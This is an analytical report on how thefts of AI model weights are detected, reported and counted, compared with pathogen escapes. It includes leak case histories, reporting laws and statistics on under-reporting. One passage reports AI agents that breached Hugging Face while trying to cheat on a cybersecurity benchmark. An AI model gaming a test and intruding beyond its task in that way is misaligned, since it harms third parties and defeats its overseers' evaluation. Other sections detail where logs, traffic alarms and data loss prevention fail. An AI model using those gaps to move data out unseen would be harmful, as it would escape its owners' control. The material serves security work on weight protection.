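Large files are harder to move, which can slow a thief down and help investigators work out what he took. WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of what it held. The CIA particularly wanted to know whether WikiLeaks also had the Gold folder, which contained the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The task force concluded "with moderate confidence" that it did not, for three reasons. The folder was better protected than the rest. WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools, although Gold held newer ones that were easier to exploit. The folder was also harder to export because it was several terabytes in size.

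The argument from size seems the weakest of the three because, according to the same report, the thief may have taken up to 34 terabytes in total. If he could take that much, several terabytes would not have stopped him. The second reason is also uncertain, since WikiLeaks could have been holding back the best material. A record of how much data left the network would have been far better evidence than an argument about how much someone could plausibly have carried.

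Laboratories can also use the size of model weights to slow theft. Anthropic describes limits on how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its weights. Suppose a limit lets out 20 gigabytes a day (the numbers here are invented). A two-terabyte model would take 100 days to leave, giving the owner time to notice an unusual flow of data. A 200-megabyte adapter, which could be the only difference between a deliberately misaligned model and a public one, would take about 15 minutes. Research on compressing model weights suggests that size protects even large models less than these figures imply. A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop an insider from carrying a drive out of the building.

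### When the contrast with pathogens holds

A file is not always harder to detect than a pathogen. We can compare the two roughly by treating the discovery of a copy as having two chances. The owner's records and alarms reveal the copying with chance d. The copy surfaces, meaning that it becomes reachable by someone who could recognise it, and someone then does recognise it, with chance s. If the two are independent, the chance that someone notices the leak is:

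1 − (1 − d)(1 − s)

The table compares a few invented values with pathogens from the earlier table, where doctors diagnose each case with a chance of 10%.

| Leak or escape | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|
| Pathogen that does not spread between people | 10% |
| Copy from a poorly monitored system, kept private (d = 5%, s = 10%) | 15% |
| Copy from a well monitored system, kept private (d = 60%, s = 10%) | 64% |
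| Pathogen that spreads well and evenly (R = 2) | 83% |
| Copy from a poorly monitored system, published by the thief (d = 5%, s = 95%) | 95% |

The difference in traces is greatest when a contagious pathogen makes people ill and a thief quietly copies a file from a system that nobody monitors. The theft can be easier to detect than the infection if the infection causes no symptoms or stops at one worker, and the thief has to move a large file past a working alarm. The theft is also easier to detect if he publishes the file, because it can reach thousands of people in a day, and they don't need a laboratory test to see that it exists.

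In Vault 7, d was in practice close to zero and s was close to one. The theft became public because Schulte gave the files to an organisation that publishes secrets, which prosecutors said he did for revenge. Someone who takes a deliberately misaligned model to use it, sell it or study it privately has good reason to avoid publicity. Discovering such a leak depends almost entirely on the owner's monitoring, and a small research group that keeps adapters on a shared cluster may do very little monitoring.

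## How known leaks of model weights came to light

Most of what we know about leaks of model weights comes from people who posted the weights online. The table lists the best-documented leaks up to November 2026.

| Leak | What got out | Who noticed, and how | Time from copying to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Image models and source code | The company announced a breach while people were sharing the files online | About a day |
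| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Four language models | Internet users found a download link on the forum 4chan | A week at most |
| Mistral's "miqu", January 2024 | A compressed language model | Users grew suspicious of a file posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Unknown, probably four months at most |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Some customers' "incomplete models" | The company found an intruder, and its investigation later found that the breach had affected models | Unknown; the company disclosed the effect on models 34 days after finding the breach |

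### Leaks that surfaced as files

NovelAI sells a service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022 an intruder broke into its private code repositories and took its image models and the software for running them. The company told its users about the breach within about a day, around the time the files began to spread. It is unclear from the public record whether NovelAI discovered the theft through its own monitoring or because the files had appeared. The delay between theft and discovery was short either way, but knowing how the company found out would show whether it would have noticed a thief who kept the models private.

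Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. By 3 March someone had posted a link to all four on 4chan. Someone else then suggested on Meta's code page that the company share the same link to save bandwidth. Meta asked websites to take copies down but had no way to recover them all. Whoever leaked the files had probably downloaded them as an approved researcher or got them from one, so the original download would have looked no different from hundreds of legitimate ones.

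The Mistral leak took slightly longer to identify. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face without saying where it came from. Users noticed that it behaved much like a model the French company Mistral offered only as a paid service. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model.

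Nobody has said publicly when that employee made the copy. Mensch said that Mistral finished the model's main training on 27 September 2023, the day it released another model, Mistral 7B, so the copy was probably no more than four months old when it surfaced. As with Vault 7, a list that dates leaks by publication may put this one in the wrong year.

LLaMA and miqu both leaked through people their owners had allowed to have a copy. Better alarms on Meta's or Mistral's own computers would have helped little, because the unauthorised copying probably happened on someone else's. The more outsiders a laboratory shares a model with, the less useful its own logs are for detecting leaks. The same is true of research models, such as a deliberately misaligned model that a group sends to collaborators at another university.

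### The Fireworks AI breaches

Fireworks AI found its breaches without anyone posting a model, as far as the public record shows. According to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, Fireworks spotted an intruder using internal credentials to reach settings that some customers used in evaluation jobs. Its first notice, which was badly incomplete, said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

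*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) dates that first notice to 9 October, three days after the company discovered the breach. The company issued an updated notice on 9 November. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says the investigation had by then found that the early October breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Anyone compiling a list of leaks in late October would have read the first notice and left Fireworks out.

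The later breach was quicker to find. Criminals attacked an outside cloud provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own job. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected the intrusion and dealt with it on 24 October. It took longer to work out what the intruders had reached. Greig reports that Notion, a software company and Fireworks customer, first heard of the incident on 2 November and learned only on 6 November that the intruders might have accessed its customers' data. Claims Journal cites an unnamed person who said that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

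I'm not certain that Fireworks belongs in the table. "Incomplete models" most likely means checkpoints from unfinished training, and 杨 also reads the phrase as unfinished model weights. But the company says the breach had an "impact" on these models, which could mean that the intruders copied them or only that they could have. Someone who requires proof of copying would leave the case out. I would include it as a probable leak, since a criminal who can read a file can usually copy it, but the table would be more reliable if Fireworks said whether the models were copied.

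The intruders may not have wanted the weights. Fireworks believes they were "LLMjacking", which means taking over a company's access to AI models and reselling it. Greig quotes Google researchers who say this can run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. Charges that large get noticed, but copying a model adds far less to the bill, so a thief who came only for the weights might have gone unnoticed on the same systems.

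### Incidents that are not quite leaks

Several other incidents look like leaks of weights but don't clearly meet the definition. They still show how companies learned that someone had got in.

In 2024 researchers at the security firm Wiz broke into three platforms that host AI models, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, to test their security. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) quotes one of them as saying that they "accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", including models. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the providers, which fixed them. Criminals could have reached private models on these platforms earlier, but the tests don't show that anyone stole one.

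The use of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by a group of outsiders is one of the few cases that show how a leading laboratory found out about unauthorised access. 24tv.ua's *Скандал вокруг Anthropic* says the group began using the model on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the programme giving selected companies access to it. A member of the group later showed Bloomberg screenshots and a demonstration. Anthropic responded on 21 April, two weeks after the access began. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a statement, obtained by Agence France-Presse, in which a spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access".

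That wording suggests Anthropic learned of the access from the press, although it doesn't rule out an earlier internal alarm. The group got in through a computer system for outside contractors, and the company may watch the storage that holds its weights far more closely, so the episode is only weak evidence about whether Anthropic would notice someone copying a model. But it shows that a well-funded laboratory can miss two weeks of activity on a model it considers dangerous, and that this activity came to light because one of the people involved wanted to talk about it.

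Headlines can also make stolen code look like a leak of weights. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reports that Mistral code offered for sale in September 2026 closely resembled material from a leak in May. Mistral denied a new breach. Because the material was code, neither event belongs in the table. If it had been weights, someone counting every sale would have recorded two leaks where there may have been one.

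### What revealed them

Publication revealed two of the four leaks in the table, LLaMA and miqu. Fireworks discovered its own breach, although it took a month to disclose that models were involved. The NovelAI leak could belong to either group.

No one found a copy that a thief had been keeping private in any of the four cases. Such copies seldom come to light, so we would expect this whether they are rare or common. None of the four cases is known to have involved a deliberately misaligned model. People were eager to get LLaMA and NovelAI's models, but fewer would download a model that researchers had trained to deceive its users, and perhaps fewer would be willing to post it.

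The discovery times in the table are short because most involve people who posted the weights soon after getting them. The record also begins in 2022, so it can't yet include a leak that takes five years to surface.

### The most capable closed models

No developer appears to have disclosed a theft of weights from one of the most capable closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service or an approved host. RAND counted one or arguably two irreversible leaks, probably meaning LLaMA and miqu. Meta and Mistral had given copies of those models to outsiders before the leaks, so we can learn little from either case about a developer that keeps every copy on systems it controls.

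Developers have disclosed no thefts of model weights, but they might have failed to notice one, or noticed it and said nothing. OpenAI has kept an intrusion from the public, although that one didn't involve weights. Outsiders learned of it in July 2024, when the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but decided against telling the public, partly because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners.

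Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 is the best recent evidence of how a leading developer sees the risk of weight theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company delayed the main training of a new model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warns of hackers working for governments, insiders with access, people hired under false identities and employees pressured by outsiders.

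Warnings of that kind are weak evidence, because companies selling shares list everything that could go wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate". The delay is stronger evidence, because Anthropic itself warned investors that pauses in training could hold back revenue and leave it behind competitors. It must have thought that its existing safeguards, which presumably protected its earlier models, weren't good enough for the new one. The delay doesn't show that anyone took the earlier models, but it makes the lack of a disclosed theft less reassuring than it would be if the company had thought its protection adequate all along.

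Neither NDTV nor CBS News mentions an actual theft in its account of the filing. This is some evidence that the company knew of none, because American investors can sue over a prospectus that omits an important fact, and courts have allowed cases against companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had come true. A company that knew someone had stolen its best model would take a serious legal risk by writing only that hackers "could" steal it. But the threat of a lawsuit can't reveal a theft that the company hasn't noticed.

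### Which leaks developers must report

Governments can improve the record by requiring developers to report leaks. The table compares three sets of AI rules with the much older American rule for dangerous pathogens.

| Rule | Status in November 2026 | What triggers a report | Who must hear, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published July 2025 | "A serious cybersecurity breach", including "exfiltration of model weights" | The EU's AI Office, within 5 days of the developer becoming aware |
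| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | The same injury condition as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| US select agent rule | In force | "Theft or loss" of a listed pathogen or toxin, or its release | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, immediately on discovery |

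California's SB 53 would miss almost every leak that this report is about. A developer that discovered someone had copied its best model would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless it had led to someone's death or injury. Someone would also have to connect that harm to the stolen copy. Large developers do have to publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, but Californians may never hear about a theft.

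New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill in 2025, covering "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights". The incident didn't have to injure anyone, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The state then amended the act to follow California's definitions, which require death or bodily injury. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline, but it doesn't apply to leaks that cause no death or bodily injury.

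Of the three AI rules, only the EU code requires companies to report a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone, and a reasonable suspicion of theft is enough. But the code binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign when it came out. The AI Act, the law behind the code, requires every developer of a sufficiently powerful model sold in the EU to report serious incidents, but it defines these by their harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that hasn't signed the code could argue that a theft with no known victims doesn't qualify. The act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, which may well include a deliberately misaligned model that they never intend to let out of the laboratory.

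All three AI rules also set a threshold for how much computation went into training. We can check it against LLaMA. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, a short piece of text. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (65 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

Rules in California and New York cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 180 times as many as the largest LLaMA used. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, about 18 times as many as that LLaMA, is powerful enough for its strictest duties. Miqu was about the same size as the largest LLaMA, and NovelAI's image models were much smaller. If the LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI leaks happened today, the developers would probably not have to report any of them under these rules. The thresholds make sense for rules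 about catastrophic risk, but they exclude most of the small models that researchers train to misbehave. California's rules could still cover a misaligned version of a very large model, since they count the original training as well as the fine-tuning.

### The comparison with pathogens

The American rule for listed pathogens, known as select agents, sets a much lower threshold for reporting. A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must report it immediately, "even if the select agent or toxin is subsequently recovered". It must also report a release that exposes a worker or gets past the primary barriers, such as a safety cabinet, even if nobody falls ill.

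American laboratories reported 639 releases under this rule between 2004 and 2010, and only 11 of them involved an infection. A rule with California's injury condition would have covered at most those 11, or less than 2% of the reports. The other 628 are still useful because they show how often containment fails and where. AI developers produce no comparable record of near misses.

Under the pathogen rule, too, a laboratory can report only the losses it discovers. Registered laboratories must keep inventories, but these don't help if a worker takes a drop from a vial and grows more of the pathogen at home. The rule's advantage is that laboratories must report the losses they do find.

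### What reaches the public

The Fireworks breaches show that what the public learns about a theft depends heavily on the kind of data stolen. The intruders also obtained details of Uber drivers, and American states require companies to notify people whose driver's licence details are stolen. TechRadar could therefore report that the breach exposed the licences of 2,567 people in Massachusetts, 3,430 in South Carolina and 1,873 in Rhode Island. For the models, the public has only the phrase "a limited set of accounts". Fireworks was hosting them for other companies, and the three AI rules require a model's developer, not its host, to report.

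Even a leak that a developer reports to the authorities may not reach a public list. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary that combines and anonymizes them. Readers could learn, for example, that developers reported three incidents in a year, but not whether any of them was a theft of weights or had already been covered in the press. The government's count may therefore become more complete than the public one, while outside researchers still rely on press reports.

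## How missing cases distort the count

A count of leaks compiled from press reports will miss some, and how many depends on p, the chance that a leak is counted. Because p varies a great deal between kinds of leak, missing cases distort comparisons as well as totals. If p were the same for every kind, an incomplete list could still show which kinds are common and which laboratories are careless.

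### From leaks to a count

Suppose leaks happen independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per laboratory-year. Over an exposure of E laboratory-years, the number of leaks then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE. Suppose also that each leak has the same chance p of reaching the count, whatever happens to the others. If the count is k, there were k leaks that someone found and some number m that nobody did. Adding up the probabilities for every possible m gives:

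P(k known leaks) = Σₘ [e^(−λE) (λE)^(k+m) / (k+m)!] × [(k+m)! / (k! m!)] p^k (1 − p)^m

The first bracket is the chance that k + m leaks happen, and the rest is the chance that exactly k of them reach the count. The two (k+m)! terms cancel, and the sum over m contributes a factor of e^(λE(1−p)), which leaves:

P(k known leaks) = e^(−λEp) (λEp)^k / k!

The count also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λEp. With more laboratory-years, the usual estimate, the count divided by E, becomes more precise but approaches λp rather than λ.

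Counts alone cannot show whether cases are missing, because an incomplete count of common events follows the same distribution as a complete count of rare ones. An observed rate of 2% a year could mean a 2% leak rate with every leak found, or a 20% leak rate with one in ten found. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021) point out in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* that the assumption that every event was reported (p = 1) always fits the data.

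Statisticians sometimes try to separate λ from p by using other facts about each observation. Brennan and colleagues tested this by simulating 5,000 data sets of 50 observations for each setting, with one factor affecting how often events happened and another affecting how often people reported them. However strongly the second factor affected reporting, the 95% range of its estimated effect included zero, so a researcher with one such data set could not have been sure whether the factor made reporting more or less likely. They recommend using expert knowledge from outside the data. With only four well-documented leaks of model weights, we have even less hope of estimating p from the list alone.

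*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) makes the common assumption that every event has the same chance of being reported. If the chances differ from leak to leak, the formula still holds, with p as the average over all the leaks that happened. The assumption that leaks are reported independently matters more. If one investigation uncovered five old thefts at once, for example, the average count would still be λEp, but individual counts would vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, and the intervals in the rest of this section would be too narrow.

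### Comparing lists with different gaps

As an invented example, suppose pathogens and model weights both escape at a rate of 2% per laboratory-year, and we have 1,000 laboratory-years of each. We should expect 20 escapes of each kind. If p is 0.6 for pathogens and 0.1 for weights, the lists will contain about 12 pathogen escapes and 2 weight leaks. A reader would conclude that pathogens escape six times as often. A standard statistical test would seem to confirm this, because if the expected counts were equal, a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The expected counts do differ, but only because p differs. Equal counts would be just as misleading, since weights would have to leak six times as often as pathogens to produce them.

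Ecologists have the same problem when they detect a larger share of the animals in one habitat than in another. Archaux, Henry and Gimenez (2012), in *When can we ignore the problem of imperfect detection in comparative studies?*, simulated pairs of habitats with equal numbers of animals. With 50 plots per habitat and an average of 50 animals per plot, a gap in p of only 4 to 8 percentage points gave a 50–90% risk of wrongly concluding that one habitat had more animals. With 100 plots and 100 animals per plot, a gap of 4 points raised the risk above 90%. Collecting more data made the error more likely because it reduced the random noise that had obscured the difference in p.

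Leak counts are much smaller than these animal counts, so a gap of a few points would hardly matter, but the 50-point gap in the illustration matters even with 14 cases. Archaux and colleagues note that a comparison can be more reliable when p is low but similar in both groups than when it is higher but uneven. Two lists that each include 10% of leaks would give roughly the right ratio, although small counts would make it noisy. If one list included 45% of leaks and the other 90%, equal leak rates would look like a twofold difference.

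The same problem affects comparisons over time. Canadian laboratories must report incidents in which people come into contact with pathogens. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) gives 4.64 such incidents per 100 licences in 2017 and 9.44 in 2018. Balbontin and colleagues don't know whether incidents or reporting increased, but suggest that laboratories may have become more aware of the duty to report. Since p cannot exceed 1, better reporting could explain the whole rise only if laboratories reported less than half their incidents in 2017. The rate then fell to 6.12 in 2019. Greater awareness doesn't easily explain this fall, because laboratories that have learned to report incidents would probably keep doing so.

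### An illustration with four known leaks

Suppose 200 laboratory-years of work with restricted models have produced four known leaks. In three of them, someone published the weights. In the fourth, a thief kept the copy private, but the owner discovered the theft. Suppose also that a published copy has a 90% chance of being counted and a concealed theft has a 10% chance. These numbers are invented, but the split between published and concealed leaks resembles the real record, in which the LLaMA and miqu leaks were discovered through publication and Fireworks AI found its own breach.

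Dividing each count by its own p gives an estimate of how many leaks of that kind happened.

| Kind of leak | Known | p | Estimated true number | Share of known leaks | Share of estimated leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published copy | 3 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 75% | 25% |
| Concealed theft | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 25% | 75% |
| Total | 4 | | 13.3 | | |

The correction raises the estimated leak rate from 4/200, or 2% per laboratory-year, to 13.3/200, or about 6.7%. Three quarters of the estimated leaks are thefts that publication would never reveal, so a laboratory that read only the list would worry mainly about people posting its models online instead.

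Applying one average p to the whole list can give the wrong total. The midpoint of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.5, which would give a corrected total of 8 instead of 13.3. The correct overall p is 4/13.3, or 0.3, because most of the leaks that happened were of the kind that is hard to find. We can only calculate that after correcting each kind separately.

The estimate of ten concealed thefts depends on a single case. If the owner had missed that one too, the estimate would have been zero, and if the owner had found two, it would have been twenty. Even if the expected number of concealed thefts is ten, there is a 37% chance (e^(−1)) that none of them reaches the list.

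A single case gives a very imprecise estimate. After one observed event, the exact 95% interval for the expected number of observed events runs from 0.025 to 5.57, a 220-fold range. At the lower end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or more events, and at the upper end only a 2.5% chance of seeing one or fewer. Dividing by 0.1 gives an expected 0.25 to 56 concealed thefts, or 0.13% to 28% per laboratory-year. The lower end can be below one, even though we know that one theft happened, because it is an average.

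Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats p as known. The estimate would be 20 concealed thefts if p were 0.05 and 5 if p were 0.2. A laboratory would have to test its own alarms and records to learn which value is closer to the truth.

### When the worst cases are the ones that go missing

The value of p may also depend on how much harm a leak does. Doctors get more chances to diagnose a pathogen as it spreads, so the escapes missing from a list are mostly the ones that did little harm. The missing model thefts may instead be the most harmful ones, because a skilled thief is harder to notice than a clumsy one and can probably do more with the model afterwards.

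This would matter even if the list of thefts were otherwise fairly complete. The next table uses invented numbers for 100 events, ten of which do a hundred times as much harm as the others.

| Events | Number | Harm from each | Found, if they are pathogen escapes | Found, if they are thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90 | 1 | 18 (p = 0.2) | 81 (p = 0.9) |
| Serious | 10 | 100 | 9 (p = 0.9) | 2 (p = 0.2) |
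| Share of all events found | | | 27% | 83% |
| Share of all harm found | | | 84% | 26% |

The list of thefts includes three times as many events as the list of pathogen escapes, but less than a third as much harm. Multiplying the average harm of the known thefts by a corrected number of thefts would still badly underestimate the total harm, because known thefts average 3.4 units of harm, while all thefts average 10.9. The same calculation would overestimate the harm from pathogen escapes, because known escapes average 34 units.

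There are exceptions for both pathogens and thefts. Canada's rules require laboratories to report accidents whether or not anyone falls ill, so its records contain many harmless ones. Balbontin and colleagues count 361 confirmed incidents between 2016 and 2022 in which people came into contact with pathogens. The laboratories rated 84% of the incidents as negligible or minor, and 96% of the 781 people involved did not become infected. We can't work out p from these figures, because the Canadian authorities don't know how many incidents go unreported. But they show that a list need not consist mainly of severe cases if laboratories must report accidents and not only illnesses.

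Severe cases can also be missing from the count. Canadian laboratories rated only two of the 361 incidents as major. In one of these, investigators could not tell whether the worker had caught the infection in the laboratory or from an outbreak in the surrounding region. Doctors are more likely to notice a severe illness, but they may still not know where the patient caught it. The worldwide influenza epidemic of 1977 has no confirmed source.

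The most striking exception among digital intrusions happened in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents ran on OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and the attack used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, which most thieves could not manage. Yet according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

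Breaking in and staying hidden are different skills, and agents trying to do well on a benchmark may have had little reason to hide. Any such example is also limited as evidence, because we only hear about intruders whom somebody noticed. The Hugging Face case shows that capable intruders don't always escape notice, but p could still be low for capable thieves who want to stay hidden.

The outsiders who used Anthropic's Mythos model are an exception of the opposite kind, because they went unnoticed for two weeks without much skill, apparently by keeping to harmless tasks. Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that their breach "didn't require a sophisticated attack".

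Two other considerations weaken the argument about thieves. If a stolen model is published, more people will download it the more capable it is, so more people will have a chance to recognise it. Laboratories also tend to guard their most dangerous models most closely, so they should be more likely to notice when one of those is stolen.

I think the argument is right about thieves who want to keep a model to themselves, but puts too much weight on skill. Whether a thief means to publish seems to affect p far more than his skill does, which is why the illustration divides leaks by publication. Among concealed thefts, p could fall as harm rises, because better thieves would push it down, or rise, because better protection of dangerous models would push it up. We have too few cases to tell which effect is larger.

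### When the count is zero

No developer has disclosed a theft of weights from one of the most capable closed models. Dividing zero by p gives zero however small p is, so we need an upper bound instead of an estimate.

The chance of a zero count is e^(−λEp). We can take the upper bound to be the leak rate at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher rate would make the zero even more surprising. That happens when λEp = 3.0, so:

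upper bound on λ = 3/(E × p)

If every leak reached the count (p = 1), the upper bound on the leak rate would be the usual 3/E. With 200 laboratory-years and no known leaks, the rate could then be up to 1.5% a year, or three leaks in total. With p = 0.1, it could be up to 15% a year, or 30 leaks. To show that the rate is below 1% a year, we would need 300 laboratory-years without a known leak if p = 1, and 3,000 if p = 0.1. If p could be arbitrarily close to zero, the rate has no upper bound.

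*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* summarises the 727 reports of theft, loss or release that American laboratories working with listed pathogens made between 2004 and 2010, none of which was a report of theft. If every theft reached the record, the upper bound on the theft rate is 0.15% per laboratory-year, using Klotz and Sylvester's figure of 2,044 laboratory-years for the same period. But an inventory check can miss a theft. If laboratories noticed and reported only one theft in ten, the bound would be about 1.5% per laboratory-year, which allows for 30 thefts in those seven years. The estimates of pathogen escapes did not have this problem, because there were at least some infections to count.

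A count of zero leaks is also weaker evidence if it covers a short period. A thief who copied a model last month may not have had time to use it, so recent laboratory-years should get less weight than older ones.

### Entries that should not be there

A list can also contain too many cases. Of the same 727 American reports, 88 were of lost pathogens, but follow-up confirmed only one loss, so counting the reports alone would have overstated losses by a factor of 88. The confirmed loss was a shipment of the fungus *Coccidioides immitis*, which the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a commercial shipping facility.

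Less of Canada's data had to be excluded. Balbontin and colleagues set aside 101 of 928 reports, or 11%. Not all 101 were false alarms, because some reports concern microbes in the lowest risk group, which the law doesn't cover. When a laboratory had sent several reports about one incident, the team kept only the latest. The system received one report of a stolen pathogen, in 2019, after a student threatened to steal one. Follow-up showed that no theft had taken place, which reduced Canada's count of thefts from one to zero.

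The Fireworks breaches show how duplicates could enter a list of AI leaks. According to Claims Journal, Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and any of them might have to publish its own notice if hackers reached its data. Greig reports that Notion published one. Uber also notified several states. Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* says Uber dated the hack of its service provider to 9 October, but Fireworks discovered its first breach on 6 October. Someone matching incidents by date could easily list Uber's notice as a separate breach.

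Duplicate reports are worth recording before they are removed from the count, because they can help estimate how many incidents went unreported. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses repeated reports of the same incident to estimate how often people report. The first report shows that the incident exists, and the later ones show how quickly reports come in. If incidents attracted two independent reports on average, about 14% would attract none. This method won't work for the Fireworks notices, because Notion heard about the breach from Fireworks, so the notices aren't independent. It is also of little use for concealed thefts, which outsiders may have no chance to report.

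Loose use of the word "leak" also creates false entries. Fortune (2026) described Mythos as having "leaked" when outsiders had gained access to the model but not, as far as anyone has reported, to its weights. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that such access was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the 40 approved companies probably had permission to use the model. If he is right, unauthorised access is much more common than theft of weights, and a list that mixes the two will mostly count cases of unauthorised access.

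Some people also have reasons to claim thefts that never happened. A criminal can try to sell old or worthless files as newly stolen, and a hacker can get attention by claiming to have breached a famous laboratory. Tim Mackey, a software security specialist, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was effectively a challenge, and compared it to a hacking contest in which claims of unauthorised access count as success. A rumour that a model was secretly stolen is especially hard to disprove, because the owner's systems would look the same whether or not it was true.

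False entries do more damage once we correct for missing cases. If they reach the list at a rate of φ (phi) per laboratory-year, the average count is E(λp + φ). Dividing by E and then by p gives:

λ + φ/p

With p = 0.1, each false entry therefore adds ten leaks to the corrected total. In the illustration with four known leaks, the concealed theft accounts for 10 of the estimated 13.3. If the theft turned out to be a rumour, the corrected total would fall to 3.3. Anyone correcting a list should check its entries first, starting with the kinds of leak that are hardest to find.

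## Records, alarms and decoys on the owner's systems

When a thief keeps a stolen model private, the owner's own computers may be the only place where anyone could notice the theft. The earlier comparison with pathogens used illustrative chances of detecting the copying, 5% on a poorly monitored system and 60% on a well monitored one. The real chance depends on what the owner records and whether anybody checks the records before they expire. Owners have five main tools.

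| Tool | What it records | What it misses | How long the evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | Which account opened a file, and when | Copying that looks like normal work; copies on a host's or partner's systems | Until the log expires, commonly after 90 days |
| Traffic monitoring | How much data left, when, and for what address | Copies on removable drives; copying inside a cloud host's own network | Alarms are immediate, but traffic records expire like other logs |
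| User activity monitoring | Behaviour that is unusual for a particular person or account | Insiders who copy models as part of their job | As long as the owner keeps the history |
| Inventory with hashes | Every copy the owner knows about | The theft itself; altered copies | Indefinitely |
| Decoy | Any use of a false file, password or service | Anyone who never touches the decoy | As long as the owner keeps the alert |

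### Access logs

A storage system's access log records each time an account opens a file. On a research cluster, every experiment that runs a model also reads its whole weights file, so copying a model can look the same as using it. RAND points out that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full weights, so commercial developers can put them behind an interface that resists copying. But researchers who fine-tune a misaligned model or study its internal workings usually need the weights themselves, so they can't restrict access as tightly.

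Someone also has to read a suspicious log entry before it is deleted. In 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, secretly tested the defences of a large federal agency. The agency kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days, and its security software kept suspicious files for 30 days. The agency had moved other records into long-term storage without analysing them.

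Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. Mandiant, a part of Google that sells breach investigations, found that intrusions using a stealthy program called BRICKSTORM lasted an average of 393 days. With 90-day logs, the records of how an intrusion of that length began would have expired about ten months before anyone looked for them. Even if the CIA had kept full audit logs for 90 days, its record of the Vault 7 copying would have expired in July 2016, more than seven months before WikiLeaks published any of the files.

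Logs can also omit important details. On some of the federal agency's servers, the default log recorded the name of each program that ran but not the instructions it received. Such a log could show that someone ran a copying program but not which file they copied.

Intruders who control a computer may be able to change its records. When CISA tested one agency's defenses, the agency's analysts got the timeline of the break-in wrong because they trusted file dates that the testers had altered. Mandiant recommends sending logs immediately to a separate central store, with an alarm that sounds if they stop arriving.

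### Outgoing traffic

RAND's assumption that large models are easier to monitor holds only if someone has set an alarm for unusual amounts of data. During the 2023 test, a bug in one of the testers' programs produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. A model with four billion weights at two bytes each is about that size.

Some organisations also use data loss prevention software, which inspects outgoing traffic for sensitive content and blocks it. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024) describes a week of tests on a cloud system that the department considers one of its most valuable. The inspectors ran more than 100 tests and sent out over a gigabyte of fictitious personal records. The software blocked none of it, and the department's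 analysts noticed nothing, even during the final test, which the inspectors designed to set off an alarm. The department had never run the regular tests of this software that federal rules required.

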